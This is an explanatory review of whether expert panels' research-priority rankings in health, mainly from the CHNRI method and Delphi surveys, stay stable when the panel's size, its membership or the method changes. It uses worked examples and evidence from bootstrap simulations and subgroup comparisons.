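# How stable expert rankings of research priorities are when the panel's size, its members or the method changes

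## How expert panels rank research ideas, and what it means for a ranking to be stable

Research priority setting means deciding which questions in a field most deserve money and attention. Organisers often draw up a long list of research ideas, ask a panel of experts to score each one, combine the scores into one ranking, and publish it as a guide for funders. Health researchers have worked this way for more than two decades, and conservation scientists run similar exercises.

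Panels rank research ideas by opinion because nobody can look up the value of a study that has not been run. *Approaches, tools and methods used for setting priorities in health research* (Yoshida, 2016), a review of 165 priority-setting exercises in health research from 2001 to 2014, gives two further reasons. There are many competing ideas, and the effects of research are hard to predict or measure. A choice is still necessary because money is short. *A WHO global research priority agenda for wasting and nutritional oedema*, which concerns severe undernutrition in young children, was produced quickly because nutrition funding had fallen drastically.

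A ranking is stable if the same ideas stay at or near the top when the organisers enlarge the panel, replace its members or change the method. Most exercises are run only once, so funders rarely see this checked.

### The CHNRI method step by step

The CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative that developed it, was the most common procedure in Yoshida's count, used in 26% of the exercises. *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools* reports more than 200 published studies using it. The standard instructions are in *Setting Priorities in Global Child Health Research Investments* (2008), by Rudan, Gibson and colleagues.

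The organisers first set the context. Rudan (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, says they should tell the scorers the population, the disease burden, the geographic limits, the time scale and how much risk the funder will accept. These choices affect the ranking. Rudan (2025), in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, reports that panels in the first 50 exercises mostly used a ten-year horizon and tended to favour research on delivering existing treatments, while horizons of 20 or 30 years moved priorities towards discovery.

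Organisers then choose the criteria. The standard set has five: whether a study could answer the question, whether the answer would lead to an effective intervention, whether health services could deliver that intervention, how much disease it could remove, and whether it would reduce inequity. Organisers may alter this set. Only about a third of the first 50 exercises kept the original five, and one used 13.

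The organisers then ask experts for ideas, merge those that overlap and drop the badly framed ones. In the first 50 exercises, more than 3,000 experts sent in about 10,000 ideas, and fewer than half (4,282) reached the scoring stage, an average of 86 per exercise. The average panel had 48 scorers. Song, Adeloye and colleagues (2024), in *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, wrote to nearly 1,000 members and affiliates of a professional society and had 42 people score the final list of 163 ideas.

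Each scorer works alone and judges every idea against every criterion by answering yes-or-no questions. Yes counts as 1 and no as 0. A scorer who knows the subject but cannot decide enters 0.5, and one who does not know enough leaves the field blank. In the 2008 instructions, each criterion has three questions (for example, whether the research could remove 5%, 10% or 15% of the disease burden), but later exercises, including the one on pandemics, often ask just one.

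Averaging happens twice. For each criterion the organisers add up the answers an idea received and divide by the number of people who answered, so that a blank drops out of both the sum and the count. They then average over the criteria. With five criteria the research priority score of an idea is

RPS = (S₁/n₁ + S₂/n₂ + S₃/n₃ + S₄/n₄ + S₅/n₅) / 5

where S₁ is the sum of the answers on the first criterion, n₁ is the number of answers that were not blank, and so on. The result lies between 0 and 1.

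A made-up case with three ideas, four scorers and, for brevity, two criteria shows the arithmetic.

| Idea | Answerability, scorers 1 to 4 | Average | Equity, scorers 1 to 4 | Average | Research priority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0.5, 1 | 3.5/4 = 0.875 | 1, 0.5, 0, 1 | 2.5/4 = 0.625 | 0.75 |
| B | 1, 0.5, 1, blank | 2.5/3 = 0.833 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.79 |
| C | 0, 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.5/4 = 0.375 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 0.44 |

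B narrowly ranks first. If scorer 4 had answered no instead of leaving the question blank, B's average for answerability would have been 2.5/4 and its overall score would have been 0.69. A would then have ranked first, and C would still have been last.

Leaving out blanks keeps uninformed guesses out of the average, but it also means that different people score different ideas. The rank of a technical idea that few scorers understand may depend on a handful of specialists, who may well favor their own subject.

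The score is best read as a measure of "collective optimism", as Rudan and colleagues describe it. A score of 0.79 means that about four fifths of the informed answers were favourable, with half-points counted, not that the research has a 79% chance of success.

The formula has variants. Funders or members of the public can set a minimum for each criterion and give the criteria different weights. In the 2008 worked example, an idea with criterion scores of 60, 80, 70, 60 and 80% has a plain average of 70% and a weighted average of 69.5%, so the weights barely change its score. *A research agenda for digital payments of health workers* multiplied the criterion scores instead. This is a bigger change, because one low score reduces a product more than it reduces an average. An idea that scores 0.9 on three criteria and 0.3 on the fourth ranks above an idea that scores 0.7 on all four if the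 scores are averaged, but below it if they are multiplied.

### Delphi surveys, James Lind Alliance partnerships and best-worst scaling

In a Delphi survey, participants answer a questionnaire, receive an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own, for up to four rounds. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* gives 8 to 20 people as the usual panel size. Rudan, who led the development of the CHNRI method and so is hardly neutral, objects that a Delphi process gives organisers and forceful participants too many chances to influence everyone else. This objection applies most to face-to-face versions. When participants see only an anonymous summary, no single colleague can pressure them, though the summary still pulls their answers towards the middle.

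The James Lind Alliance is a British non-profit initiative that brings patients, carers and clinicians together to choose research questions. According to its *How does a JLA PSP work?*, its partnerships first survey these groups for unanswered questions, then remove any that existing research has settled and put the rest to an online vote. The 25 to 30 highest-ranked questions go to a workshop, where participants agree on a "Top 10". They alternate between discussing and ranking the questions in small groups and reviewing them all together, according to the James Lind Alliance's guidebook (2021). Because participants settle the final order through discussion, it can't be recalculated from individual scores. More than 150 partnerships had published their lists when Crocker, Moore and colleagues wrote *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*.

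In best-worst scaling, respondents choose among ideas instead of rating each one as they do in the CHNRI method, so a generous respondent cannot give every idea a high score. A respondent sees a small random subset of the list, perhaps four ideas, picks the best and the worst, and then gets another subset. With four ideas, these two picks settle five of the six possible pairs. In the simplest analysis, an idea's score is the number of times respondents picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. The approach grew out of paired comparison. *Ideometrics* (Rudan and Sheikh, 2025), a survey of more than 70 methods for handling ideas, traces paired comparison to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927.

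### Three measures of stability

Top-list overlap is the number of ideas that the top lists of two rankings have in common. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, used it on an exercise in which 91 people scored 205 ideas about newborn health. They compared top-20 lists and counted a result as stable when at least 15 of the 20 ideas matched, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. The common advice that 45 to 55 scorers are enough comes from this study.

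The overlap between two panels' top-20 lists is hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. If both panels scored the newborn exercise's 205 ideas at random, each idea in one top 20 would have a 20 in 205 chance of being in the other, so about 2 ideas would match on average (20 × 20 / 205). The expected number is higher when there are fewer ideas to rank. It is between 4 and 5 for 86 ideas, the average in the early CHNRI exercises, and 10 for 40 ideas. Fifteen matches would therefore be much less impressive with 40 ideas than with 205.

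Rank correlation compares two rankings across all their ideas. If there are no ties, Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an idea's two ranks and n is the number of ideas. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0. If the ideas in the table above moved from the order B, A, C to A, B, C, the coefficient would be 0.5.

On long lists, the rank correlation can be very high even when the top of the list changes a great deal. Suppose the ideas in places 11 to 20 on a list of 205 swap with those in places 21 to 30. Half of the top 20 has changed, yet the rank correlation is still 0.999, because no idea moved more than ten places. The overlap between the two top 20s would be more useful to a funder with money for 20 projects, while the correlation would be more useful to someone who wants to know which half of a field's ideas the experts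 take seriously.

Delphi researchers often use a third measure, the share of item medians reproduced. *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* reports on three large surveys, with 175, 333 and 553 participants, about what medical trial reports should contain and which outcomes matter in burn care. The researchers drew smaller groups of participants at random, took the median rating of each item, and calculated the share of medians that matched those of the full group. They called a share of 80% or more high. This measure tests whether items would keep their ratings, which is a looser test than whether they would keep their order, since many items on a short rating scale have the same median.

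### The bootstrap

Ideally, one would test a ranking by recruiting a hundred fresh panels from the same population of experts. That would be too expensive, so statisticians use the bootstrap, which treats the scorers already recruited as a stand-in for the population. A computer picks scorers at random from the panel, putting each one back before the next pick, until the sample has the required size. Some people appear two or three times and others not at all. The computer then ranks the ideas from the sampled scorers' answers and repeats the whole procedure, typically 1,000 times.

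In the small example, one possible draw of four is scorer 1, scorer 2, and scorer 4 twice. A then scores 0.94, B 0.75 and C 0.44, so A replaces B at the top. If many draws put A first, we cannot tell from the data which of the two belongs there.

Song and colleagues ran 1,000 such draws to put an interval around each score. Their top idea, on scaling up the production of vaccines and medicines in poorer countries, scored 0.860, with a 95% interval from 0.805 to 0.900. The scores of the next six ideas all fall within that interval.

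The bootstrap draws with replacement, so a sample of 91 drawn from 91 scorers contains only about 58 different people. Yoshida and colleagues consider this an advantage, since their 91 scorers were themselves a sample from a wider community. But the bootstrap cannot add opinions that no member of the panel holds. If a whole group of experts ignored the invitation, every artificial panel lacks them too, and Yoshida and colleagues say that their analysis could not address low response rates and self-selection.

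### Why a ranking changes

Chance is one reason rankings differ between panels. A small panel may happen to include two enthusiasts for an idea, while another drawn from the same community includes none. Adding scorers reduces this error, but halving it takes four times as many people. If a community splits evenly between yes (1) and no (0) on a criterion, the average from 15 scorers will typically miss the true split by about 0.13, from 50 scorers by 0.07, and from 100 by 0.05.

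A composition effect is a difference in rankings that comes from the kind of people on the panel. Hospital specialists and managers of rural health programmes may disagree about what matters, and with panels twice the size, researchers would measure that disagreement more precisely but not remove it. Researchers look for composition effects by comparing subgroups within a panel, or panels recruited in different ways.

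The method can also change the ranking when the panel stays the same. Experts may rank ideas differently when they discuss them than when they score them alone, or when they choose between ideas instead of rating each one. To isolate the effect of the method, a study must compare methods on the same list of ideas, with the same or closely matched experts.

Rudan and colleagues treat size and diversity together, writing that the "larger and the more diverse" the panel, the less another group's results would differ. But size and diversity have separate effects, and a panel can easily have one without the other. They also note that a different group of experts might have drawn up a different list of ideas. When organisers repeat an exercise from scratch, someone therefore has to decide which new ideas correspond to which old ones before counting any overlap.

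### Reproducible rankings and correct ones

Promoters of the CHNRI method often call it replicable. Yoshida explains that in the review this means the method is described in enough detail for others to apply it in the same way, not that repeating it gives the same results. In December 2025, Rudan and Sheikh still listed as a claim researchers could test that this kind of expert scoring gives more reproducible rankings than unstructured panels do.

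Whether a ranking is correct is a separate question from whether it is stable. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that no "gold standard" exists for opinions about future outcomes. They argue by analogy that because groups beat individuals on questions of fact, they should also do so on questions of opinion. The supporting experiment, as Rudan recounts it, asked about 200 people with expertise in one area for numerical facts. The group's average was close to the truth within that area but entirely inaccurate on another speciality.

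The analogy is weaker than it looks because experts may have come across a fact in their field before, but none of them has seen the results of a study that hasn't started.

If two equally qualified panels produce unrelated rankings, at least one of the rankings is a poor guide. But agreement between panels is not strong evidence that their rankings are correct. Yoshida lists the influence of ongoing research on scores as a drawback of the CHNRI method. A second panel from the same field would know about the same projects, and could reproduce the first panel's ranking for that reason alone.

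## The view that about fifty scorers are enough

The developers of the CHNRI method argue that collective opinion settles quickly, in response to the common objection that another group of experts would have produced a different ranking. In their view, a handful of scorers already gives a rough ranking, each new scorer changes it less than the one before, and recruiting more than about fifty adds almost nothing. Rudan made a strong version of this claim in 2025, saying that once 45 to 55 people have scored the ideas, even hundreds more cannot produce a statistically significantly different ranking, as long as all the scorers know the subject well enough.

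The view has practical appeal because a scorer who rates 205 ideas on five criteria makes more than 1,000 judgements, and most experts have other work. Yoshida and colleagues therefore define the best panel size as the smallest one that still gives a replicable result. They also draw a parallel with saturation in interview research, a term used since the late 1960s for the point at which further interviews turn up nothing new, often after 15 to 30 people. The parallel is loose, and they accept that it may not apply to numerical scores. An interviewer needs to hear a theme only once to record it, whereas an idea's rank depends on how many people favour it.

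### An early attempt with 23 experts

Yoshida and colleagues found only one earlier numerical test, *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel* (Akins, Tolson and Cole, 2005). Its panel had 23 specialists in healthcare quality and patient safety, drawn from only about 100 people in the United States who met the criteria. In the first round of a Delphi survey, each specialist rated 54 items for a patient-safety tool from 1 (unimportant) to 4 (very important). Akins and colleagues bootstrapped these ratings 1,000 and 2,000 times. The average ratings barely moved and the spread around them shrank, so they concluded that a small panel of similarly trained experts gives stable results.

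The bootstrap procedure guaranteed both findings. Each bootstrap sample contained 23 ratings drawn from the original 23, so the procedure did not simulate a larger panel. The software recorded each sample's average, and the mean of many such averages is always almost exactly the original average. For the first item, both were 3.64. The spread for that item fell from 0.568 to 0.116 because the first number measures how much individual experts differ from one another, while the second measures how much averages of 23 experts differ. In theory, the second number should be 0.568/√23, or 0.118.

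Yoshida and colleagues interpret the resamples as imaginary panels of 1,000 and 2,000 people, and object that 23 people are too few to support such an expansion. Their objection holds whether or not that interpretation is correct, because resampling adds no new opinions.

The same data suggest that a ranking from this panel would have been imprecise. The third item averaged 3.46, with a 95% interval from 3.12 to 3.79, and 41 of the 54 item averages fall inside that interval. This mattered little to Akins and colleagues, who wanted to choose items for the tool, not rank them. Part of their argument still holds. Experts with the same training probably disagree less than a mixed group would, so an organiser would need fewer of them. But the study had no mixed group for comparison.

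### Ninety-one scorers and 205 ideas about newborn health

Yoshida and colleagues had a much better data set in the newborn-health exercise. For each panel size they tried, from 15 to 90, they drew 1,000 bootstrap samples and compared the ranking from each with the ranking by all 91 scorers. They required the two rankings to share 15 of their top 20 ideas, and also to reach a rank correlation of 0.95 over the whole list.

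| Scorers in the sample | Median overlap with the full panel's top 20 | Share of the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 60% |
| 50 | 14 | 70% |
| 55 | 15 | 75% |
| 90 | 16 | 80% |

The paper gives the last share as 85%, but 16 of 20 is 80%. At 55 scorers, the middle half of the samples shared 14 to 16 ideas with the full panel. The median rank correlation reached 0.95 at 45 scorers, with the middle half of the samples between 0.94 and 0.96.

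This is a strong result by the standards of people who hold this view. Even 15 scorers matched 12 of the top 20 ideas, compared with about 2 expected by chance. Going from 15 to 55 scorers adds three more matches, and going from 55 to 90 adds only one. An organiser with 55 completed forms could reasonably decide that another 35 aren't worth chasing.

The familiar range of 45 to 55 scorers combines the results of two tests, with 45 coming from the rank correlation and 55 from the top-20 overlap. At 50 scorers the median overlap was 14, one short of the threshold Yoshida and colleagues had set. A funder who mainly cares about the top of the list should therefore treat 55 as the recommended number.

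Yoshida and colleagues chose both thresholds and call them stringent, mostly because chance would produce so little agreement. But beating chance is a low standard, since it only shows that the experts were not answering at random. The number of scorers needed also depends heavily on the threshold for the overlap. If 12 of the top 20 ideas must match, 15 scorers are enough, but 14 matches would require about 50 scorers and 16 would require close to 90, nearly the whole panel. With a threshold of 15, a quarter of the top 20 can still change from one sample to the next.

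It is also doubtful that opinion "saturates" in any strong sense. Halving the random error in an average takes four times as many people, so going from 15 to 55 scorers removes almost half of it, and going from 55 to 90 removes about a fifth of what is left. Averaging noisy ratings should therefore produce a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens. Yoshida and colleagues found the speed surprising and asked for research to explain it, but ordinary sampling error may be most of the explanation. If so, the error keeps falling as the panel grows, but each further reduction of the same size takes more additional scorers.

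Rudan's 2025 wording is stronger than the data support. Yoshida and colleagues did not test whether any two rankings differed significantly. Their largest sample had 90 people, so the simulation does not show how hundreds of extra scorers would affect the rankings. They also compared each sample with the panel it came from, which is an easier test than comparing two separate panels.

### A second test on three Delphi surveys

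Yoshida and colleagues had only one data set and asked others to repeat the analysis on several exercises, with the numbers of scorers and ideas made equal. Rudan wrote in 2025 that an entirely independent group had recently replicated the finding in its own priority-setting exercise. He cites *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* (2024), by Manyara, Purvis and colleagues, but the surveys in that study did not set research priorities, and the number it arrived at was not 45 to 55.

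The data came from the first rounds of the three surveys, before the participants had seen one another's answers. One of the two surveys on trial reports covered trials that use surrogate endpoints (stand-ins for the outcome that matters to patients), and the other covered trials of social and psychological treatments. The researchers drew 1,000 samples at each size from 20 to 500. The table gives the share of item medians that matched those of the full group.

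| Participants in the sample | Surrogate endpoints (175 people, 22 items) | Social and psychological trials (333 people, 77 items) | Burn care (553 people, 88 items) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% | 61% | 73% | 67% |
| 40 | 77% | 71% | 81% | 76% |
| 60 | 82% | 77% | 84% | 81% |
| 80 | 86% | 81% | 86% | 84% |
| 160 | 86% | 86% | 90% | 87% |

(The paper's text gives the first average as 68%.) Manyara and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 participants, because they defined high replicability as 80% and doubling a group from 80 to 160 added only three percentage points. An average of 90% required 200 people. Here too, the gains shrink as the group grows, with no clear size at which to stop.

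The burn care survey passed 80% with 40 participants, the one on surrogate endpoints with 60, and the one on social and psychological trials with 80. If the required size can double from one topic to another under the same method, no single number will suit every exercise. Manyara and colleagues themselves say that groups need to be larger where consensus is harder to reach.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the top-20 overlaps, because an item's median depends only on its own scores, while its rank also depends on the scores of the other items. Tied medians make the median test easier to pass, but differences in how strictly people score make it harder. If a sample happened to contain stricter people who rated every item one point lower, none of the medians would match, but the ranking would be the same.

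Manyara and colleagues estimate that the newborn-health exercise needed about 85 scorers to reach their standard of 80%, or 16 of the top 20. The study that Rudan cites as a replication therefore suggests a panel well above 55 for the CHNRI data.

One result in the paper does favour small groups. Delphi organisers usually keep an item if, say, at least 70% of participants call it critical and fewer than 15% call it unimportant. The share of items that met such a rule was 69% with 20 participants and 68% with 500. A small group will therefore produce a list of about the right length, but it is unknown whether the list would contain the same items as a large group's, because the researchers counted only how many passed.

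### Experiments on what groups know

Proponents also cite experiments with factual questions, which Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues published as a companion paper in 2016. Second-year medical students in Edinburgh served as the experts, 122 to 175 at a time. They had 30 seconds to answer each question with a number. Ten questions came from the first-year medical course (how many bones does an adult have?), ten from general knowledge (how long is the film *Casablanca*?) and ten from astronomy (how many moons does Saturn have?).

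The researchers treated the group's median answer as one more student's and ranked everyone by total error. The median came 35th of 168 in medicine, 21st of 176 in general knowledge and 12th of 171 in astronomy. So the group did best, relative to its members, in the subject they knew least about. This is probably because some students knew the medical answers and beat the group, whereas in astronomy everybody guessed and the median avoided the wildest errors. Even so, the median answer for the distance to Sirius was 6,900 light years, when the true distance is about 9.

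Within medicine, the group was exactly right or close on most of the easier questions. But its median for the number of bases in the human genome was about 23 million, when the answer is 3 billion. The group's total error was larger in medicine than in general knowledge, mainly because of two such questions. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the collective knowledge of a group with expertise should "always be very close to the true value".

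The group's mean did much worse than its median, ranking 127th of 168 even in medicine, because a few absurdly large answers raised it. The CHNRI method also uses means, but it avoids this problem because answers must be from 0 to 1.

A fourth experiment was closer to CHNRI scoring. The researchers showed 122 students 20 pairs of celebrities and asked whether one was older than the other. When everyone had to answer yes or no, the majority was right on 18 pairs, and eight students were right on 19. When students could also answer "not sure" or leave a blank, as CHNRI scorers can, the group got 19 right. The improvement came from one pair, Dustin Hoffman and Robert De Niro, where the score for the right answer rose from 44% to 52%. Rudan and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could be due to chance.

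These experiments don't directly show how many scorers a panel needs, because they compared a group with its individual members and never varied the group's size. Rudan and colleagues did, however, suggest that a fairly small, highly selected group may predict better than a large one, and that this justified the early CHNRI exercises, in which 10 to 15 leading experts did the scoring. They also cited work by others in which groups of the best performers did as well with five members as with more.

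The two papers appeared in the same series but recommend quite different panels. Both could be right if the leading experts in a field agree with one another much more than ordinary experts do, because 12 of them might then give a ranking as stable as one from 50 others. But this would need testing on real priority scores, and in the newborn-health data a sample of 15 ordinary scorers missed eight of the full panel's top 20.

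### How planners use the numbers

These figures now serve as planning rules, whatever their limits. *Setting stakeholder-led research priorities for advancing Sexual and Reproductive Health and Rights*, which describes a CHNRI exercise in Bangladesh, lists as a strength that more than 50 people contributed to each of its five themes. It cites the 2016 simulation for high reproducibility in the "top 15–20 ranked questions" with as few as 45 to 55 experts, but only 15 of the top 20 matched in that simulation.

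Delphi planners use the newer figures. Krishna, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *The COMBAT Project*, plan a survey on which complications of children's brain tumour surgery researchers should report. They aim to recruit 100 professionals and 100 patients or carers, and to finish with 80 of each. To support these numbers, they cite replicability of around 80% with 60 to 80 people and 83% with 80 to 160 (the averages in the three-survey study run from 84% to 87% at those sizes). They add that 20 to 30 people per group may be enough. The three-survey study includes the same suggestion, but groups of that size reproduced only 64% to 77% of the medians there, which Manyara and colleagues call moderate.

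In *Establishing a core outcome set for use in trials*, Gray, Armit and colleagues (2026) aim to agree on outcomes for trials in children with severe asthma attacks. They plan to recruit 180 people so that about 80 complete the third and final round, and they expect replicability above 80% at that size. That expectation matches the first-round result for 80 people, but by the third round the participants will have seen the group's answers twice and probably moved closer together. Those who stay to the end may also differ from those who drop out, so the estimate could be too low or too high. The participants will be clinicians and parents from six world regions, so 80 finishers means about seven clinicians and seven parents per region.

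Other planners still follow older rules that call for smaller panels. *Proposing the use of a physiotherapist navigator*, a Canadian Delphi study that began in 2025, used a minimum of 10 to 18 respondents and aimed to recruit at least 23. *Protocol for the development of a global core outcome set*, on surgery for a rare tumour in children, starts from a minimum of seven people per group but plans to invite 20 to 30. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends 10 to 30 experts for a uniform panel and 30 or more, sometimes up to 60 or 90, for a mixed one. It also cites a review of Delphi studies on healthcare quality indicators in which the median panel had 17 members.

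### Panel sizes in practice

The first 50 CHNRI exercises averaged 48 scorers, which is within the recommended range, but panel sizes varied greatly. Most of the figures below come from Rudan's history of the method.

| Exercise | Scorers | Ideas scored |
|---|---|---|
| Child health in South Africa (2007) | 6 | 63 |
| Services for mental disorders (2007) | 24 | 100 |
| Primary health care (2008) | 20 | 69 |
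| Five WHO exercises on child deaths (from 2009) | 13 to 45 | 61 to 156 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (2021) | 34 | 230 |
| Pandemic preparedness (2024) | 42 | 163 |

Some panels are very large. In India, 893 experts scored ideas on maternal, newborn and child health and nutrition. In Malawi, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, 191 people scored 90 ideas on preventing mother-to-child transmission of HIV.

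The WHO exercises matter most here, because Rudan credits them with directing global funding towards the main causes of child death. They took place before the 45-to-55 figure was published, and the largest of the five panels only just reached its lower end. If the newborn-health simulation is any guide, a panel of 13 would have shared about 12 of its top 20, or slightly fewer, with a much larger panel. The South African panel was smaller than any size that Yoshida and colleagues simulated. The comparison is rough, since these lists were mostly shorter than the simulation's 205 ideas and the organisers had picked prominent experts. But the exercises from 2021 and 2024 had long lists and also fell short of the range, even though it had been published by then.

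The size of a panel can also overstate how many people judged each idea. Fifty people, the recommended number, scored questions for *A WHO global research priority agenda for wasting and nutritional oedema*, published in March 2026. But each of them chose which of four topics to score, and many answered "don't know" to some questions. The median number of usable answers across the 150 questions was only 33.

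With that many answers and scores this close together, one person can change a question's rank considerably. The top question in the WHO exercise scored 93.9 out of 100 and the twentieth scored 90.0. If one of the 33 or so people who judged the top question had disagreed on all four criteria instead of agreeing, its score would have dropped by about three points and it would have come 14th. Rudan argues that each expert in a CHNRI exercise contributes too small a fraction of the result to have undue influence on the ranking, but this holds only for an idea's score, not its rank.

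## The view that who scores matters more than how many

According to Rudan, reviewers of CHNRI exercises often object that a panel must contain hidden groups that bias its ranking. The objection holds even if scores stabilise quickly, because a stable average can still be biased. If organisers recruit at a single conference, adding scorers gives them a more precise estimate of what its delegates think, but no information about the experts who did not attend.

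### Chance error and lean

Suppose we want to know the average score that a whole community of experts would give an idea. A panel's score can miss that average for two reasons. The people who take part may differ by chance from the others whom the organisers could have recruited, and everyone within the organisers' reach may differ from the wider community. Chance errors average out to zero, so the two parts simply add up:

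expected squared error = σ²/n + b²

Here σ² is the variance of individual scores among the people who can be reached, n is the number of scorers, and b is the panel's lean, the difference between the average score of everyone who can be reached and the average score of the whole community. Adding scorers shrinks only the first term.

Suppose 60% of a community would answer yes to a question about an idea, but 70% of the people the organisers can reach would. The lean is 0.10, so b² is 0.01. Because the answers are yes or no, σ² is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21.

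| Scorers | σ²/n | b² | Typical error (square root of the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0140 | 0.0100 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.0042 | 0.0100 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.0100 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.0004 | 0.0100 | 0.10 |

Increasing the leaning panel from 50 to 500 scorers barely reduces its expected squared error. A random sample of the whole community would have no lean, and each score would have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. With 24 scorers, the sample's expected squared error would be 0.24/24, or 0.01, which is lower than the leaning panel's at any size.

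The lean can be smaller than this. In a community of two equal groups whose average scores for an idea differ by 0.3, a panel that takes 58% of its scorers from one group leans by 0.08 × 0.3, or 0.024. That is much less than the chance error of about 0.07 in a panel of 50. If 90% come from one group, the lean is 0.12, which is larger than the chance error. So who scores matters more than how many when a group that disagrees substantially is mostly missing, and less when that group is only somewhat under-represented.

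A panel's makeup can also affect its scores without affecting its ranking. If one group rates every idea 0.1 higher than another does, changing the balance between the groups shifts all the scores equally and leaves the order the same. The order can change only if the gap between the groups' ratings differs from idea to idea.

### Subgroups in the newborn-health exercise

Yoshida and colleagues, whose simulation produced the figure of 45 to 55 scorers, also compared subgroups of their 91 scorers. The 61 researchers and the 30 others (policymakers, donor representatives, programme managers and health practitioners) had 10 of their top 20 ideas in common. The 53 scorers based in high-income countries and the 38 based in low- or middle-income countries had 8 in common.

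The two income groups also differed in how highly they scored the ideas. The table shows each group's median score over the 205 ideas, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Criterion | High-income countries | Low- and middle-income countries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | 74 | 81 | 7 |
| Effectiveness | 66 | 76 | 10 |
| Deliverability | 65 | 77 | 12 |
| Potential to reduce disease | 32 | 54 | 22 |
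| Equity | 48 | 72 | 24 |
| Total score | 57 | 72 | 15 |

Researchers and non-researchers differed by no more than five points on any criterion.

One group's more generous scoring can reorder the list only because CHNRI scorers can leave blanks. Suppose the two groups rank the ideas identically and differ only by the 15 points in the last row. An idea of middling quality that all 91 people score gets about 63. If half of the lower-income scorers leave it blank, its score falls to 61 because the stricter group has more weight. Near the top of a list, a two-point drop can move an idea down many places.

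Yoshida and colleagues required 15 shared ideas out of 20 for stability, but that threshold is for comparing a sample with the whole panel, so it is too strict for the overlaps of 8 and 10 between separate groups. Two separate groups both contain chance error, so they would share fewer ideas even if income and profession made no difference. The fair benchmark is a random split. A computer would divide the 91 scorers at random into groups of 53 and 38, count the shared ideas, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If 8 or fewer matches were rare, income would be the likely explanation. Yoshida and colleagues say the overlap could be judged against samples of comparable size, but they don't report this comparison, although the raw scores are freely available.

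Their simulation allows a rough estimate of how many of the top 20 priorities two random groups would share. The averages of random groups of 53 and 38 people differ with a variance of σ²/53 + σ²/38, or about σ²/22, which is the same as for a bootstrap sample of 22 people compared with the full panel. Samples of 15 shared 12 of the top 20 with the full panel and samples of 50 shared 14, so two random groups should share 12 or 13. The estimate is the same for groups of 61 and 30.

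By this benchmark, the researchers and non-researchers fell short by two or three ideas, which could be mostly chance. The income groups fell short by four or five, at least as many as the four ideas gained by raising the panel from 15 to 90 scorers. The newborn-health data therefore support the view that who scores matters more than how many.

The subgroups largely agreed on the very best ideas. The full panel's top five all ranked in the top nine of every subgroup, and the same idea ranked first in all four. Further down, the combined list was much closer to the high-income scorers' list than to the lower-income scorers'. Its top 20 shared 17 ideas with the high-income group's top 20 and 11 with that of the lower-income group, which made up 42% of the panel. A random group of the same size (38 of the 91 scorers) would share about 15. Five of the lower-income group's top ten ideas missed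 the combined top 20, compared with one of the high-income group's.

### Seventeen scorers from each income group

*WHO global research priorities for traditional, complementary, and integrative (TCI) medicine* (Ahn, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a later exercise that used the CHNRI method to rank 157 ideas with 34 scorers, 17 from each income group. It gives a separate top ten for each group, and the two lists share four ideas: traditional medicines for diabetes, traditional medicines for blood fats, dangerous interactions between herbs and drugs in older patients, and traditional exercise to prevent frailty.

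An overlap of four out of ten is close to what a random split would produce. Two random groups of 17 differ from each other as much as a bootstrap sample of eight or nine people differs from its panel. In the newborn-health data, even samples of 15 matched only 60% of the top list, so two random groups of 17 might share about half of theirs.

Ahn and colleagues warn that groups of 17 are small, but still explain the differences between them by the groups' circumstances. High-income scorers ranked herb-drug interactions first, while lower-income scorers ranked diabetes first. The researchers attribute the high-income group's choice to ageing populations that take many medicines. But that group scored herb-drug interactions at 0.827 and diabetes, in third place, at 0.822. If one of the 17 had changed one of five answers on herb-drug interactions from "yes" to "undecided", the topic's score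 would have dropped by 0.006 and the order would have changed.

One disagreement is harder to explain by chance. Lower-income scorers ranked the contribution of traditional health practitioners to fighting malaria, tuberculosis and chronic disease second, with a score of 0.950. This topic missed the combined top ten, where the lowest score was 0.795, so the high-income scorers must have given it about 0.64 or less. That gap of at least 0.3 is far wider than the gaps of 0.08 to 0.18 on the four shared ideas.

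Equal numbers did not give the groups equal influence. The combined top ten contains nine of the high-income group's ideas and five of the lower-income group's. Chance may explain some of this, but generous scoring could also be responsible. People who give most ideas nearly full marks hardly separate them, so stricter scorers decide the order. If that happened here, inviting equal numbers from both groups is not enough to balance a panel.

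### Burn care, India and dementia

The strongest evidence against large composition effects comes from the burn care survey, one of the three Delphi surveys that tested sample size. Of its 794 participants, 668 were clinical staff or researchers from 77 countries, according to *Establishment of a core outcome set for burn care research*. *Secondary analysis of data from a core outcome set for burns* (Davies, Davies and colleagues, 2022) compared participants from richer and poorer countries. The groups agreed on 91% of 88 outcomes in the first round and 92% of 100 in the second, and their top tens were also much alike.

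This is a looser test than comparing two rankings. If agreement means that both groups would keep an outcome or both would drop it, two groups that each kept 68% of the outcomes at random (about the share that passed in this survey) would agree on 56%. Agreement of 91% is still far better than chance. The second-round figure is weaker evidence, because by then everyone had seen the group's earlier answers.

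Where the groups disagreed, the lower-income participants wanted to include the outcome and the high-income participants wanted to exclude it. This matches the difference in generosity in the newborn-health exercise. Under a rule that keeps every item above a fixed threshold, a group that scores more generously keeps more items, even if both groups rank the items in the same order.

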